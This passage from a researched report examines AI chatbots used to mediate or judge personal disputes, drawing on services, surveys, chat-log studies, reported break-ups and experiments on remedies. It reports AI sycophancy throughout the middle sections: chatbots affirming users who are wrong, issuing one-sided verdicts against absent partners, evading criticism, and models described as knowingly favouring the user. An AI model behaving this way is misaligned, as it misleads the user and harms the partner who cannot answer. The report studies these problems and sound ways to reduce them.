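Companies and governments have so far aimed such tools mostly at disputes about money. The largest with available figures is amica, an Australian government-backed website for separating couples. It has handled more than 17,000 matters, according to Rowland's *Low-cost online tool 'amica' assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*. Amica draws on 1,300 family-law scenarios to suggest a percentage split of the couple's property, and a lawyer checks every suggestion.

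One partner chooses amica and invites the other, who can refuse, according to amica's *Common questions*. The couple can first see the suggested split for free. They then pay A$297 for a written agreement on property or parenting, and A$990 for draft court orders on property, with reductions for some people on low incomes. Either partner can change the suggested split and explain why, according to amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property*.

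The suggestion can't be appealed because it isn't binding. Even a signed property agreement is enforceable only after a court is satisfied that it is fair and approves it, according to Legal Aid Western Australia's *amica*. Couples who don't seek approval don't have the fairness of their agreement checked by a court.

The same guide describes amica one, a one-sided version that uses the user's own finances and their estimate of their former partner's. It gives only an estimate, and its suggestion is more accurate if the former partner joins. Few chatbots distinguish between one-sided and two-sided information in this way when one partner asks for a verdict.

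Private services tend to be smaller. Legal Futures' *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service* describes Simply Resolved, a British company that contacts both sides and starts only if both agree. Each side pays £25 for a chatbot, Molly, to nudge their financial offers closer together. If that fails, a human mediator takes over for a further fee. At the time of the article, the company had completed one full mediation, about a commercial debt.

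Adri, an American service, lets the parties take part at different times, and its owner expects consumers to use it directly, according to LawSites' *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026). Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* gives withheld deposits and missing refunds as examples of disputes that rarely reach a mediator because of the cost. An imperfect AI mediator is easier to defend in these disputes because the parties would often have no mediator otherwise.

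Some "robot mediators" can work with almost no information about the dispute. Raconteur reports that one settled a claim for £2,000 in unpaid counselling fees in under an hour, but quotes a lawyer who calls the technology essentially "blind bidding", in which each side makes offers that the other can't see. A program like this can be even-handed because it handles only numbers, so it couldn't help Ines and Tom.

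People can also agree to use an AI's opinion without handing over the whole dispute. In a landlord-tenant case described in the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, a human mediator asked ChatGPT for a settlement figure and kept it secret. Both sides agreed to accept that figure if they couldn't settle. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, $5,000 below the chatbot's figure. They may have thought the chatbot was neutral or preferred a deal they could control to a figure they couldn't see.

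### From strangers to people who share a home

None of these trials had an AI mediate between two people who lived together. In Bergen and Kraus's study, the participant's housemates were fictional. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) presents a tool for couples that lets one partner upload a real conflict, mark their own negative behaviour and practise a better response with a simulated partner. Three experts gave it a favourable first assessment, but it trains one person and doesn't mediate. Vertin (2024) describes OurFamilyWizard, which uses AI mainly to help separated parents coordinate and so avoid disputes.

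The results on trade-offs probably apply best to practical disagreements. Housemates who value different things can exchange a cleaning rota for quieter evenings, much as the buyer and seller exchanged a refund for a review. A dispute over deleted messages is harder to settle with a trade, because if Tom apologised in return for something the AI had offered him, Ines might reasonably think the apology was worth less.

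The emotional results are harder to apply to couples. A seller only has to stay calm until the deal closes, but a couple may have the same argument again next week. Less anger in the chat also isn't always an improvement. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express emotion freely. If Ines stayed polite because an AI was steering her towards a compromise, Tom might never learn how hurt she was.

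People who live together also have more reason to cooperate than strangers do, so an AI might help them more than the jersey trial suggests. But they know each other's weak points, and one may depend on the other for money or a place to live. Someone who can't afford to leave may accept a bad proposal that they could easily walk away from in a role-play, and an AI that sees only the chat could mistake this for agreement.

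The danger is greatest where one partner is afraid of the other. Hearing both partners doesn't help one who can't speak safely, and anything that person reveals may be used against them later. The Australian service tells people who think they may be experiencing family violence not to use it. AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* reports that the service also analyses the tone of the couple's messages, but a frightened person's messages can still be polite.

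## Surveys and reported cases of AI used as a referee

Someone who wants an outside opinion on a quarrel today will probably consult an ordinary chatbot, without the other person. Surveys and chat logs give a rough idea of how common this is. Couples and therapists have described the results, mostly in cases that went badly.

### Two much-quoted figures

Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that nearly half of the under-30s in one survey had used AI for relationship advice, and that 30% of teenagers talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", but the organisations behind the two surveys describe the findings differently.

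Match (2025) reports on a survey of 5,001 single Americans, which the dating company funds and conducts with the Kinsey Institute. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 27 had used AI in their dating lives, for example to improve a profile, write an opening message or screen for compatibility, as had 26% of singles of all ages. Ines and Tom wouldn't have qualified for the survey, and someone who only asked a chatbot to improve their profile would have counted as a user.

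Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports on a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. About a third of those who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a person. Slides by Michael Robb, who led the study, show that 758 of the teenagers were users, so the share of all those surveyed was about 24%. Robb acknowledged to Education Week (2025) that confusion may have inflated the usage figures a little. The discussions also did not necessarily involve conflict, since a serious matter could be an illness or an exam.

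### Newer surveys

Several surveys from 2026 asked about uses closer to a personal dispute. The broadest is Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), with a companion breakdown by age, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* covers about 1,000 singles, and Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children.

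*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, has the most detail on relationships. It classifies 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users", a loose label that includes anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for purposes ranging from amusement to personal advice.

| Survey | Group | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
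| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 1 in 5 |
| Match Group | US singles aged 18–39 | Deeper personal advice | 20% |
| Common Sense Media | AI users aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | Over 1 in 3 |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | AI companion users | Advice on difficult situations with other people | 53% |
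| Imagining the Digital Future Center | AI companion users | Talking about problems in personal relationships | 29% |

The last two figures are equivalent to about 14% and 8% of all adults online, which is close to Pew's 10%. This suggests that roughly one American adult in ten asks AI about personal matters. A similar share of teenagers, 12%, used chatbots for emotional support or advice in another Pew survey, according to Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

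Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a newer finding from Match and the Kinsey Institute that 64% of singles use AI in their personal lives. Its examples are again profiles and help with reading messages. When Match Group asked where younger singles turn for deeper personal advice, only 20% named AI, while 60% named friends and 60% family.

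### What chat logs count

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, so roughly seven in every thousand conversations sought guidance about a relationship.

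Figures for ChatGPT are higher but inconsistent. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* describes a study by its developer, OpenAI, in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. InternetUA reports that, according to internal OpenAI documents, about 15% of conversations concern life matters and almost half of those are about relationship problems. That would be around 7% of all conversations, but the report is second-hand.

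The tenfold range probably comes mainly from what each company counted. Anthropic included only people who asked what they themselves should do, and a single conversation can contain many messages. None of these figures is a share of people. Someone who asks about a quarrel in one of every hundred chats would answer yes in a survey, but only 1% of their chats in the logs would count.

### Advice or a verdict

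None of the figures above measures how many people ask a chatbot who was right. People who sought advice on a difficult situation could have wanted help wording an apology, and those who talked about problems in a relationship could have been venting. Anthropic's definition, which is built around questions such as "Should I…?", may leave out someone who asks only whether they were wrong to be angry.

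People often make the two requests together. One person said in the Elon research that they describe what is happening in their relationship, then ask how to fix it and what they did wrong. People can also get a verdict without requesting one. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. If Ines asked how to bring up the deleted message, an AI that replied with advice on "confronting his dishonesty" would already have ruled against Tom.

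A survey could measure this by asking people whether, in the past year, they asked an AI who was right in a disagreement with someone they know, and whether they showed that person the answer. The second question matters more for Tom, because an answer Ines keeps to herself can influence her but can't serve as a ruling.

### From private advice to a finding

In the reported cases, one partner typically consults the chatbot alone, gets a supportive answer, and brings it to the other partner as an outside opinion. Lisa Rowbottom, a registered psychologist in Edmonton, sees more people turning to AI during arguments with their partners and thinks this complicates the problem, according to CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026).

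One reason people turn to chatbots is that they answer immediately, as Kelly Gough, president of the Australian Psychological Society, points out in ABC News' *AI chatbots might feel supportive but following their relationship advice has risks*. Privacy is another motive. A woman who argued with her boyfriend about how often to have sex told the Elon researchers that she never discussed it with friends but did write to ChatGPT. "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning", she said. Her comment helps to show why a chatbot's support can be mistaken for an assessment, since it comes with reasons.

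Others may turn to AI to avoid an answer they can predict from friends. Cosmopolitan's *‘It’s cathartic’* (2025) describes a 27-year-old designer who asked ChatGPT whether to message his former girlfriend, partly because he knew his friends would probably tell him not to.

WYSU's *AI's a suck up* reports that Stanford students told Myra Cheng that AI quickly seemed to take their side. *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* (Khawaja, 2026) argues that such advice often reinforces a single narrative. By the time Ines spoke to Tom, she could have a more settled version of events than when she found the message.

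Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, an article for the technology site Futurism, has the fullest reporting on the third step. She spoke to more than a dozen people who believed a chatbot had played a key part in ending their relationship, and reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records. One man recalled his wife telling him that, according to ChatGPT, he was not a supportive partner. Several people said they felt "ganged up on".

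A Reddit user quoted in Government Technology's *Are people using ChatGPT to fight with their partners?* said that his girlfriend discussed their arguments with ChatGPT, sometimes while he was in the room.

Faith Drew, a marriage and family therapist in Arizona, calls this *triangulation*, which means bringing in a third party to ease tension between two people. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), she says it can be useful, whether the third party is a friend or a bot. It goes wrong when the person who sought advice never returns to the issue with their partner.

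### Whether AI caused the break-ups

Harrison Dupré's cases show that people use chatbots this way and that some partners find it deeply hurtful, but not how often it happens, because she looked for relationships that had ended. If 8% of American adults online talk to AI about relationship problems, that is around 20 million people, many of whom would separate in any given year even if they never used a chatbot.

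It is equally hard to judge whether chatbots caused these relationships to fail. One husband blames ChatGPT for ending a marriage of nearly 15 years within about four weeks, but the couple had also almost separated in 2023. People whose relationships are failing have more reason to seek advice, so heavy use may result from the trouble. The accounts in the article also come largely from the partner whom the chatbot criticised, so readers, like the chatbot, mostly hear one side. Harrison Dupré acknowledges this and says that some of the relationships may really have been bad.

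Researchers could get better evidence by following a large group of couples who were still together and recording how much they argued before either partner consulted AI. They could then compare couples who went on to consult AI with couples who had argued about as much but did not. Random assignment would provide stronger evidence, but few couples would agree to let a researcher decide whether they consulted a chatbot about their marriage.

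### The absent partner can't answer

The most basic and best-supported objection to a private referee is that it judges someone whose side it hasn't heard. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. Anthropic's definition of sycophancy included overconfident verdicts based on one side's account, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user.

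Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with an average of 15% in other areas). Sycophancy was more common when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), and the absent partner cannot argue the other side. However, another Claude model classified the conversations, and the 25% is not an error rate, because some of the criticised partners may have been as bad as the user thought.

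### A verdict as a weapon

A second argument is that people use the AI's answer to win the dispute, and so stop listening. In a recording that Harrison Dupré obtained, a woman is driving her wife and their two small children. She describes her complaints to ChatGPT in voice mode and asks for an analysis as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. The chatbot replies aloud that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's behaviour unfair and emotionally harmful, although no therapist has heard the complaints.

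The amount of AI-written text can have a similar effect. Another woman said her husband sent her pages of ChatGPT text disputing whatever she told him. She offered to listen if he explained in his own words what he had learned from it, but said she couldn't answer 30 pages at a time.

An AI's verdict doesn't always persuade the partner it goes against. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told the Financial Times that his girlfriend broke up with him by having ChatGPT explain how badly he had behaved. He didn't agree, so it didn't upset him much. His reaction suggests that the partner who receives a verdict may not see it as neutral. No survey has measured how often people show a partner such an answer or how often the partner accepts it.

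### Coercion and abuse

The same behaviour is more dangerous when one partner controls or frightens the other. During the car journey, the wife in the passenger seat asked not to argue in front of the children, and ChatGPT called this "avoidance through boundaries". She said her spouse often turned the chatbot on when she set a limit, such as needing to go to bed. Whether or not that marriage was abusive, the recording shows how a chatbot could give a controlling person a therapeutic-sounding reason to ignore a refusal.

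Several people Harrison Dupré interviewed said that their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse after long exchanges with ChatGPT. They strongly deny the accusations. Their spouses may have adopted a label that a chatbot supplied too easily, or may have recognised abuse for the first time. Neither a reporter nor a chatbot can tell which from one side's account.

In one case, a man said that his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well for years, until she began staying up at night to talk to ChatGPT about spiritual matters and stopped taking her medication. She followed him around the house reading out the chatbot's comments on their marriage, and police arrested her after she shoved him into a door. Court records confirmed details of the arrest. The case is better described as a mental health crisis in which a chatbot may have played a part than as a result of asking a chatbot to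 settle a dispute.

The opposite danger is that a chatbot tells a victim to compromise. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of whether models give users the help they ask for, includes a case in which a parent of two has fought with their partner every day for six months and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A good answer has to offer ways to decide, including whether there is abuse or contempt and whether both partners are willing to go to therapy. A reply that both options have merit and only the user can decide fails, even if it sounds respectful. The user never mentions abuse, so the model has to raise the possibility.

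This test item sets a standard but doesn't measure how often real victims receive bad advice. Reports on AI and divorce are also unlikely to reveal the problem, because people whom a chatbot persuades to stay don't get divorced.

The two dangers are hard to reduce together. A chatbot that readily takes the user's side will support a victim who asks for help, but also an abuser who asks for justification. A chatbot that always looks for fault on both sides will be less useful to the abuser but may leave the victim thinking they share the blame.

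### Less practice at making up

Some researchers worry that people who consult AI will get worse at handling conflict. In Scientific American, the social psychologist Anat Perry says that advice from real people causes "social friction", which is unpleasant but teaches people how to get along. *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Cheng, who fears that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

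Harrison Dupré's article describes a ten-year-old who overheard his parents fighting and texted them to ask them not to divorce. According to the father, the mother immediately asked ChatGPT for a reply.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thin. Experiments have found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people less willing to apologise, but this doesn't show that they are less able to. Most users also haven't replaced people with AI. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users would rather talk to friends or family and 11% would rather talk to AI. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that some teenagers said they had practised social skills with an AI companion and then used them with people. To settle the question, researchers would have to watch how people handle real disagreements over several years.

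### Nobody answers for a mistake

A therapist who gives harmful advice can lose their licence, and a friend who misjudges Tom may have to face him afterwards. If a chatbot misjudges him, Tom may never learn what it said and has no obvious way to complain. Cheng and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and want developers to test for it before releasing a model. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told NPR that the technology changes in weeks while laws can take years to pass.

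OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT should help a user think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. Neither the user nor the boyfriend can enforce that policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality of those with a therapist. The objection about accountability is based on gaps in the rules, and it would be stronger with examples of people who had sought a remedy and failed to get one.

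### Compared with whom?

These objections carry less weight because many people would otherwise ask a friend, who may not be patient, well informed and impartial. A woman named Kat, who uses ChatGPT to assess possible dates, told NPR that it was fairly objective and often gave better advice than her friends, who in her view can't think clearly about emotional situations. Ines's sister, like a chatbot, would hear only one side, and she might repeat the story. She might also hold it against Tom for years after the couple had made up, which a chatbot is unlikely to do.

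Friends are biased too, but in different ways, whereas a chatbot's users all get the same bias. A friend may also have met the other person in the dispute. These advantages only help people who have friends to ask.

Anthropic found that some people used Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Of the people seeking guidance, 22% mentioned having tried another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. The rest may have had other support without mentioning it, so the figure doesn't show how many were isolated. Still, someone who wants advice late at night after an argument may have nowhere to get it except a chatbot.

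### Seeing the other person's side

Users can also treat a chatbot as a sounding board for their own view instead of asking it for a ruling. The NPR journalist who interviewed Drew tried both approaches with her boyfriend, David, who had agreed to the experiment. She recorded a tense conversation between them and gave ChatGPT the transcript. It suggested that she was doing most of the emotional work in the relationship. David called this a cliché, and Cheng told her that models learn cultural stereotypes, including the idea that women do this work.

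Drew suggested asking about one's own role in a conflict. The journalist then told ChatGPT to avoid blame, sent it a message in which David said he felt accused of not listening, and asked what was missing on her side. This answer struck her as accurate, since David had been cooking for her when she worked late and putting aside his own work to talk. The couple thought the chatbot had been objective and had calmed things down a few times, but she concluded that it was quick to take sides and took a lot of effort to make useful.

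Her two questions got very different help from the same chatbot, although the transcript included both partners' words from the start. Their experience shows that someone who wants to understand their partner can get more than agreement from a chatbot, but one couple isn't enough to show that the second question generally works better.

Using a chatbot together may also help couples. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples who answered a chatbot's questions about themselves, participants valued its impartiality and thought it could act as a "sanity check" when a dispute threatened to escalate. They said it encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing about who was right. InternetUA mentions a couple who use ChatGPT during quarrels to stay calm. In these cases both partners had chosen to take part, so their experience is weak evidence of how a chatbot's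 opinion affects a partner who is shown it unexpectedly.

In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users found AI very or moderately helpful for problems in their romantic or sexual relationships, compared with 82% for learning. Thirty-five percent said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

### Help with leaving

Some relationships should end, and outside support can help a person see that. Someone whose partner has cut them off from friends might be able to describe a pattern of threats to a chatbot before they could tell anyone they know. If the chatbot recognised the danger and directed them to a specialist service, taking their account seriously would be a strength, even though the partner could not reply.

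This benefit is plausible but no better documented than many of the harms. Divorce counts can't measure it, because one spouse may say a chatbot destroyed a good marriage when the other thought the marriage was bad. Researchers would need to interview people some time after they left, and ask domestic violence workers whether chatbots had brought people to a service sooner or kept them away.

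## Matching trust to reliability through disclosure, warnings and design

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can rarely tell from the reply whether it is sound advice or flattery. Most proposed remedies aim at calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the source's reliability on the question at hand. For example, Ines could reasonably trust a chatbot a good deal on how to word a message to Tom, but much less on whether Tom was dishonest.

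### How much an affirmation should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much Ines should learn when a chatbot tells her she is right. Let p be the chance that she is right before she asks, s the chance that the chatbot affirms a user who is right, and f the chance that it affirms a user who is wrong. After an affirmation, the chance that she is right is

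sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose Ines is as likely to be right as wrong, so p is 0.5, and assume that s is 0.9. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, 11 models affirmed, on average, 51% of posters whom the AITA forum had blamed, which suggests 0.51 for f. The chance that Ines is right is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.255), or about 0.64. If she believes the chatbot affirms only one in ten people who are wrong, she will put that chance at 0.90.

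The difference of 26 percentage points is misplaced trust. Ines can make this mistake even when she reasons correctly, because her error is in what she believes about the chatbot. The table varies f and keeps p at 0.5 and s at 0.9.

| Chance of affirming a user who is wrong (f) | Chance Ines is right after an affirmation | Chance Ines is right after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 10% |
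| 0.25 | 78% | 12% |
| 0.51 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |

A lenient chatbot's criticism is therefore more informative than its praise. At an f of 0.51, an affirmation raises Ines's estimate from 50% to 64%, while a challenge lowers it to 17%. In the last row, the chatbot affirms everyone equally often, so neither answer changes her estimate.

An affirmation is even weaker evidence that Ines is right if she asks a second time whenever the chatbot challenges her. If the two answers are independent, she will get at least one affirmation 99% of the time when she is right and 76% of the time when she is wrong. If she gets one, the chance that she is right is only 57%.

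These numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast for any particular chatbot. The 0.51 figure comes from testing models from 2025 against the verdicts of a crowd that had also heard only one side. Sycophancy also varies with the model, the user's language, the topic and whether the user writes in the first person, according to research that Klem and Peters review. To calibrate their trust, a user would need s and f for their chatbot and their kind of dispute, and few people have access to either.

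### Telling people that the source is AI

Disclosure might correct people's trust without giving them these numbers. The simplest disclosure tells them that a machine wrote the answer. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated it, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

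The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

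Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion, and they described both the AI and the human as experts. People in a quarrel already have strong views, and no one has certified their chatbot as a relationship expert. But studies of personal conflicts found similar results. Cheng and colleagues found that a source label didn't change how much advice about imagined disputes influenced people. Ibrahim and colleagues put a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" above chats about people's own conflicts, and it had no detectable effect on anything they measured. This is unsurprising, since people who open a chatbot usually know it is an AI.

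Labels have made a difference elsewhere. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, but it also covers research that found hardly any such penalty. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image persuades partly by seeming to record a real event, so learning that a machine made it removes a reason to believe it. But learning that a machine wrote an argument that Tom betrayed Ines doesn't change the reasons the argument gives.

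### Warning that AI can be biased

A second kind of disclosure describes a fault in the source. In workplace experiments by Chao and Choi, a short reminder that AI can copy human bias seemed to reduce AI's advantage in perceived fairness. However, participants were rating an imagined decision, not taking advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is much closer to Ines's situation, because its participants discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot that took their side. The researchers tested the short warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a longer version adding that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity (by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations) and made people slightly less inclined to use it again, but neither clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

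Before the trial, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They could rule out an increase that large in willingness to make amends from the longer warning, but not from the shorter one. Within the margins of error, either warning could have reduced people's sense of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The trial gives good reason to doubt that warnings help much, but it doesn't prove that they have no effect.

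The most encouraging result for warnings comes from politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that was trying to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can present information selectively and that people can prompt them to manipulate. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%) and did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI.

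The two trials seem to conflict, since one warning reduced trust without clearly reducing influence and the other did the reverse. One likely reason is that the political chatbot usually argued against what people already thought, so a warning gave them a reason to resist, which they already wanted to do. The chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial agreed with its users. When a chatbot tells Ines she was right, she has little reason to look for flaws in its argument.

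The effects may also be closer in size than they look. The halving that Orchinik and Rand report amounts to about two points on a 100-point scale. If we assume that people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as the reductions that Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. The political experiments also measured attitudes before and after the conversation, which makes small changes easier to detect.

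A more specific warning may not help. In one of the political experiments, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, and this worked no better than the general warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that AI flatters others without believing it flatters them. They also found that the warnings didn't make people feel any less understood by the chatbot, so if its advice is persuasive because people feel understood, the warnings didn't address the cause.

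### Pointing out that Tom hasn't spoken

A third disclosure would be about the particular answer. The chatbot could tell Ines that it has only her account, that it doesn't know why Tom deleted the message, and that his explanation could change its answer. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand tested a notice like this.

| What the disclosure tells the user | Evidence from people's own conflicts | Evidence from other subjects |
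|---|---|---|
| The source is AI | No detectable effect | No effect on policy arguments, some effect on images |
| AI can be biased or flattering | Less trust, no clear change in influence | About half as much political persuasion |
| This answer rests on one side's account | None | Indirect |

The indirect evidence is that students in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's study made much less lopsided guesses once they had considered how strong the unseen side's arguments might be. A notice could make Ines less certain, but she still wouldn't know about the funeral.

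Some users understand the problem without a notice. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young American adults use chatbots to cope with emotions, one participant said people give AI only "a small snapshot" of what is happening to them. Another said he felt more confident once ChatGPT agreed with him, and then suggested that the other person in the dispute ask the chatbot. A notice might be most useful to the person who is shown the chatbot's answer. If the answer itself stated that the chatbot had heard only from Ines, Tom would see this when she showed him her screen.

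### Asking for the other account

A chatbot could also ask for Tom's side before giving an opinion, which is better than asking Ines to imagine it. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone else more accurately after getting that person's view directly, but not after being told to imagine it. Imagining it can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

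Zhang and colleagues built a tool for couples that gathers both partners' views and gives no verdict. It turns an argument the couple had by text into a scene with two cartoon figures, and an AI guesses what each partner was thinking at each point. Each partner corrects the guesses about themselves, then separately edits the guesses about the other. They watch the scene together only after both have finished, and then compare what one partner felt with what the other assumed.

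For Ines and Tom, the AI might guess that Tom felt guilty when he said there was nothing to see. Tom could replace this with "I didn't want to talk about her father's death", while Ines might have written "He's hiding something". They would then know exactly where they misunderstood each other, without a ruling on who was at fault.

It matters that people record their own thoughts before interpreting their partner's. In an early version that reversed this order, one person admitted to having written "what I felt, not what he felt". Ten couples tried the finished tool and said it helped them see their argument from the outside. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they understood each other better than they would have after an ordinary conversation. The tool also needs a partner who is willing to take part.

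That willingness can't be assumed, and two people who each consult their own chatbot may end up further apart. One woman Zhang and colleagues interviewed described the result as "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". She said her partner's chatbot had heard only from him and had kept making the conflict worse.

### Hiding who is asking

A model can favour the user even when it has both parties' accounts. Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about matters such as loans, inheritances and washing-up for *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Each dispute had one set of facts and an account from each party. The models always read both accounts in full and had to say whose side they took. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

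Both models the researchers tested, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, favoured the user's side. For GPT-4.1, changing a party's label from "their side" to "my side" raised the log-odds of siding with that party by an average of 9.34, enough to take the chance of a favourable verdict from about 1% to 99%. The effect varied, and in a minority of disputes GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

The models kept much of their bias when told to ignore which party was the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user on average. Replacing the labels with neutral ones such as "Person D" and "Person Q" works better, because a model can't favour the user if it doesn't know who that is.

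Christian and Mazor also showed the models the verdict of a "blind" copy of themselves before letting them decide. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. This selective agreement doesn't establish that the models knew what they were doing, but it suggests that a service should pass on the blind verdict directly and not let the model revise it. The models were not recent, and they seldom hid the user's identity without help.

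Ines could do this herself by asking Tom for his account and pasting both into a new conversation under neutral labels, without saying which is hers. She might also remove names and pronouns, which should stop a model from judging Tom more harshly for being a man. In a separate test on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor found that telling models to ignore race and gender didn't fully remove their biases, but showing them the decision of a copy that hadn't been given those details did.

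If Tom won't contribute, Ines can still retell her own account in the third person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models were more likely to withhold criticism when content came from the user than when the same content came from an unnamed third party. But in the swap tests on Reddit conflicts, a third-person retelling hardly changed GPT-4o's verdicts, probably because it kept the facts one party had chosen.

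### Withholding the verdict

A chatbot that has heard only from Ines could help her find out more instead of saying who was right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a more interview-like style, in which the model asks questions to help users reason through their situation. It might ask what the message said, whether Tom has hidden things before, and whether she has asked him why he deleted it. The last question would probably help her more than any opinion the chatbot could give.

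Declining to judge can also be a way of pleasing the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* describes "evasive sycophancy", in which a model avoids disagreeing with someone by not evaluating what they did. The study found that this often happened when users had shared their feelings, as people usually do when describing a quarrel.

Users may also take silence as approval, as people often did with the "neutral" replies that Cheng and colleagues tried. If Ines asks whether she was wrong to shout at Tom and gets a page about communication styles, she may conclude that the shouting was fine.

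A conditional answer avoids some of this. The chatbot could tell Ines that deleting the message would be a serious breach of trust if Tom was hiding an affair, but kind, if clumsy, if he was protecting someone's privacy. It could add that shouting was hurtful in either case. Ines could then see which judgments the chatbot can make from her account and which depend on Tom's.

### Two advisers who lean in opposite directions

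Ines could consult two openly partial advisers instead of looking for a neutral one. The best evidence for this idea comes from politics. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust* (2025), Shiyang Lai, Junsol Kim and colleagues reported randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o, some with a political leaning and some neutral.

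People did better with the partisan assistants, especially when the assistant's politics opposed their own. But they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. Showing people two assistants whose biases lay on either side of their own view closed this gap between perceived and actual usefulness.

The neutral assistants may have helped less because people had no reason to argue with them. If so, believing that a chatbot is impartial could do harm even when the belief is true, because people would be less likely to check its answers. In a quarrel between Ines and Tom, two advisers could each make the best case for one of them, and Ines would know that neither case was a ruling.

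This is a plausible design, but the trials didn't involve personal disputes. People can often check a political claim against other sources, but Ines can't look up why Tom deleted a message. Both advisers would also work from her account, so the one arguing for Tom would have to invent his reasons and might invent bad ones.

### Why objectivity can cost customers

Developers could make their chatbots less agreeable, but users may like them less for it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

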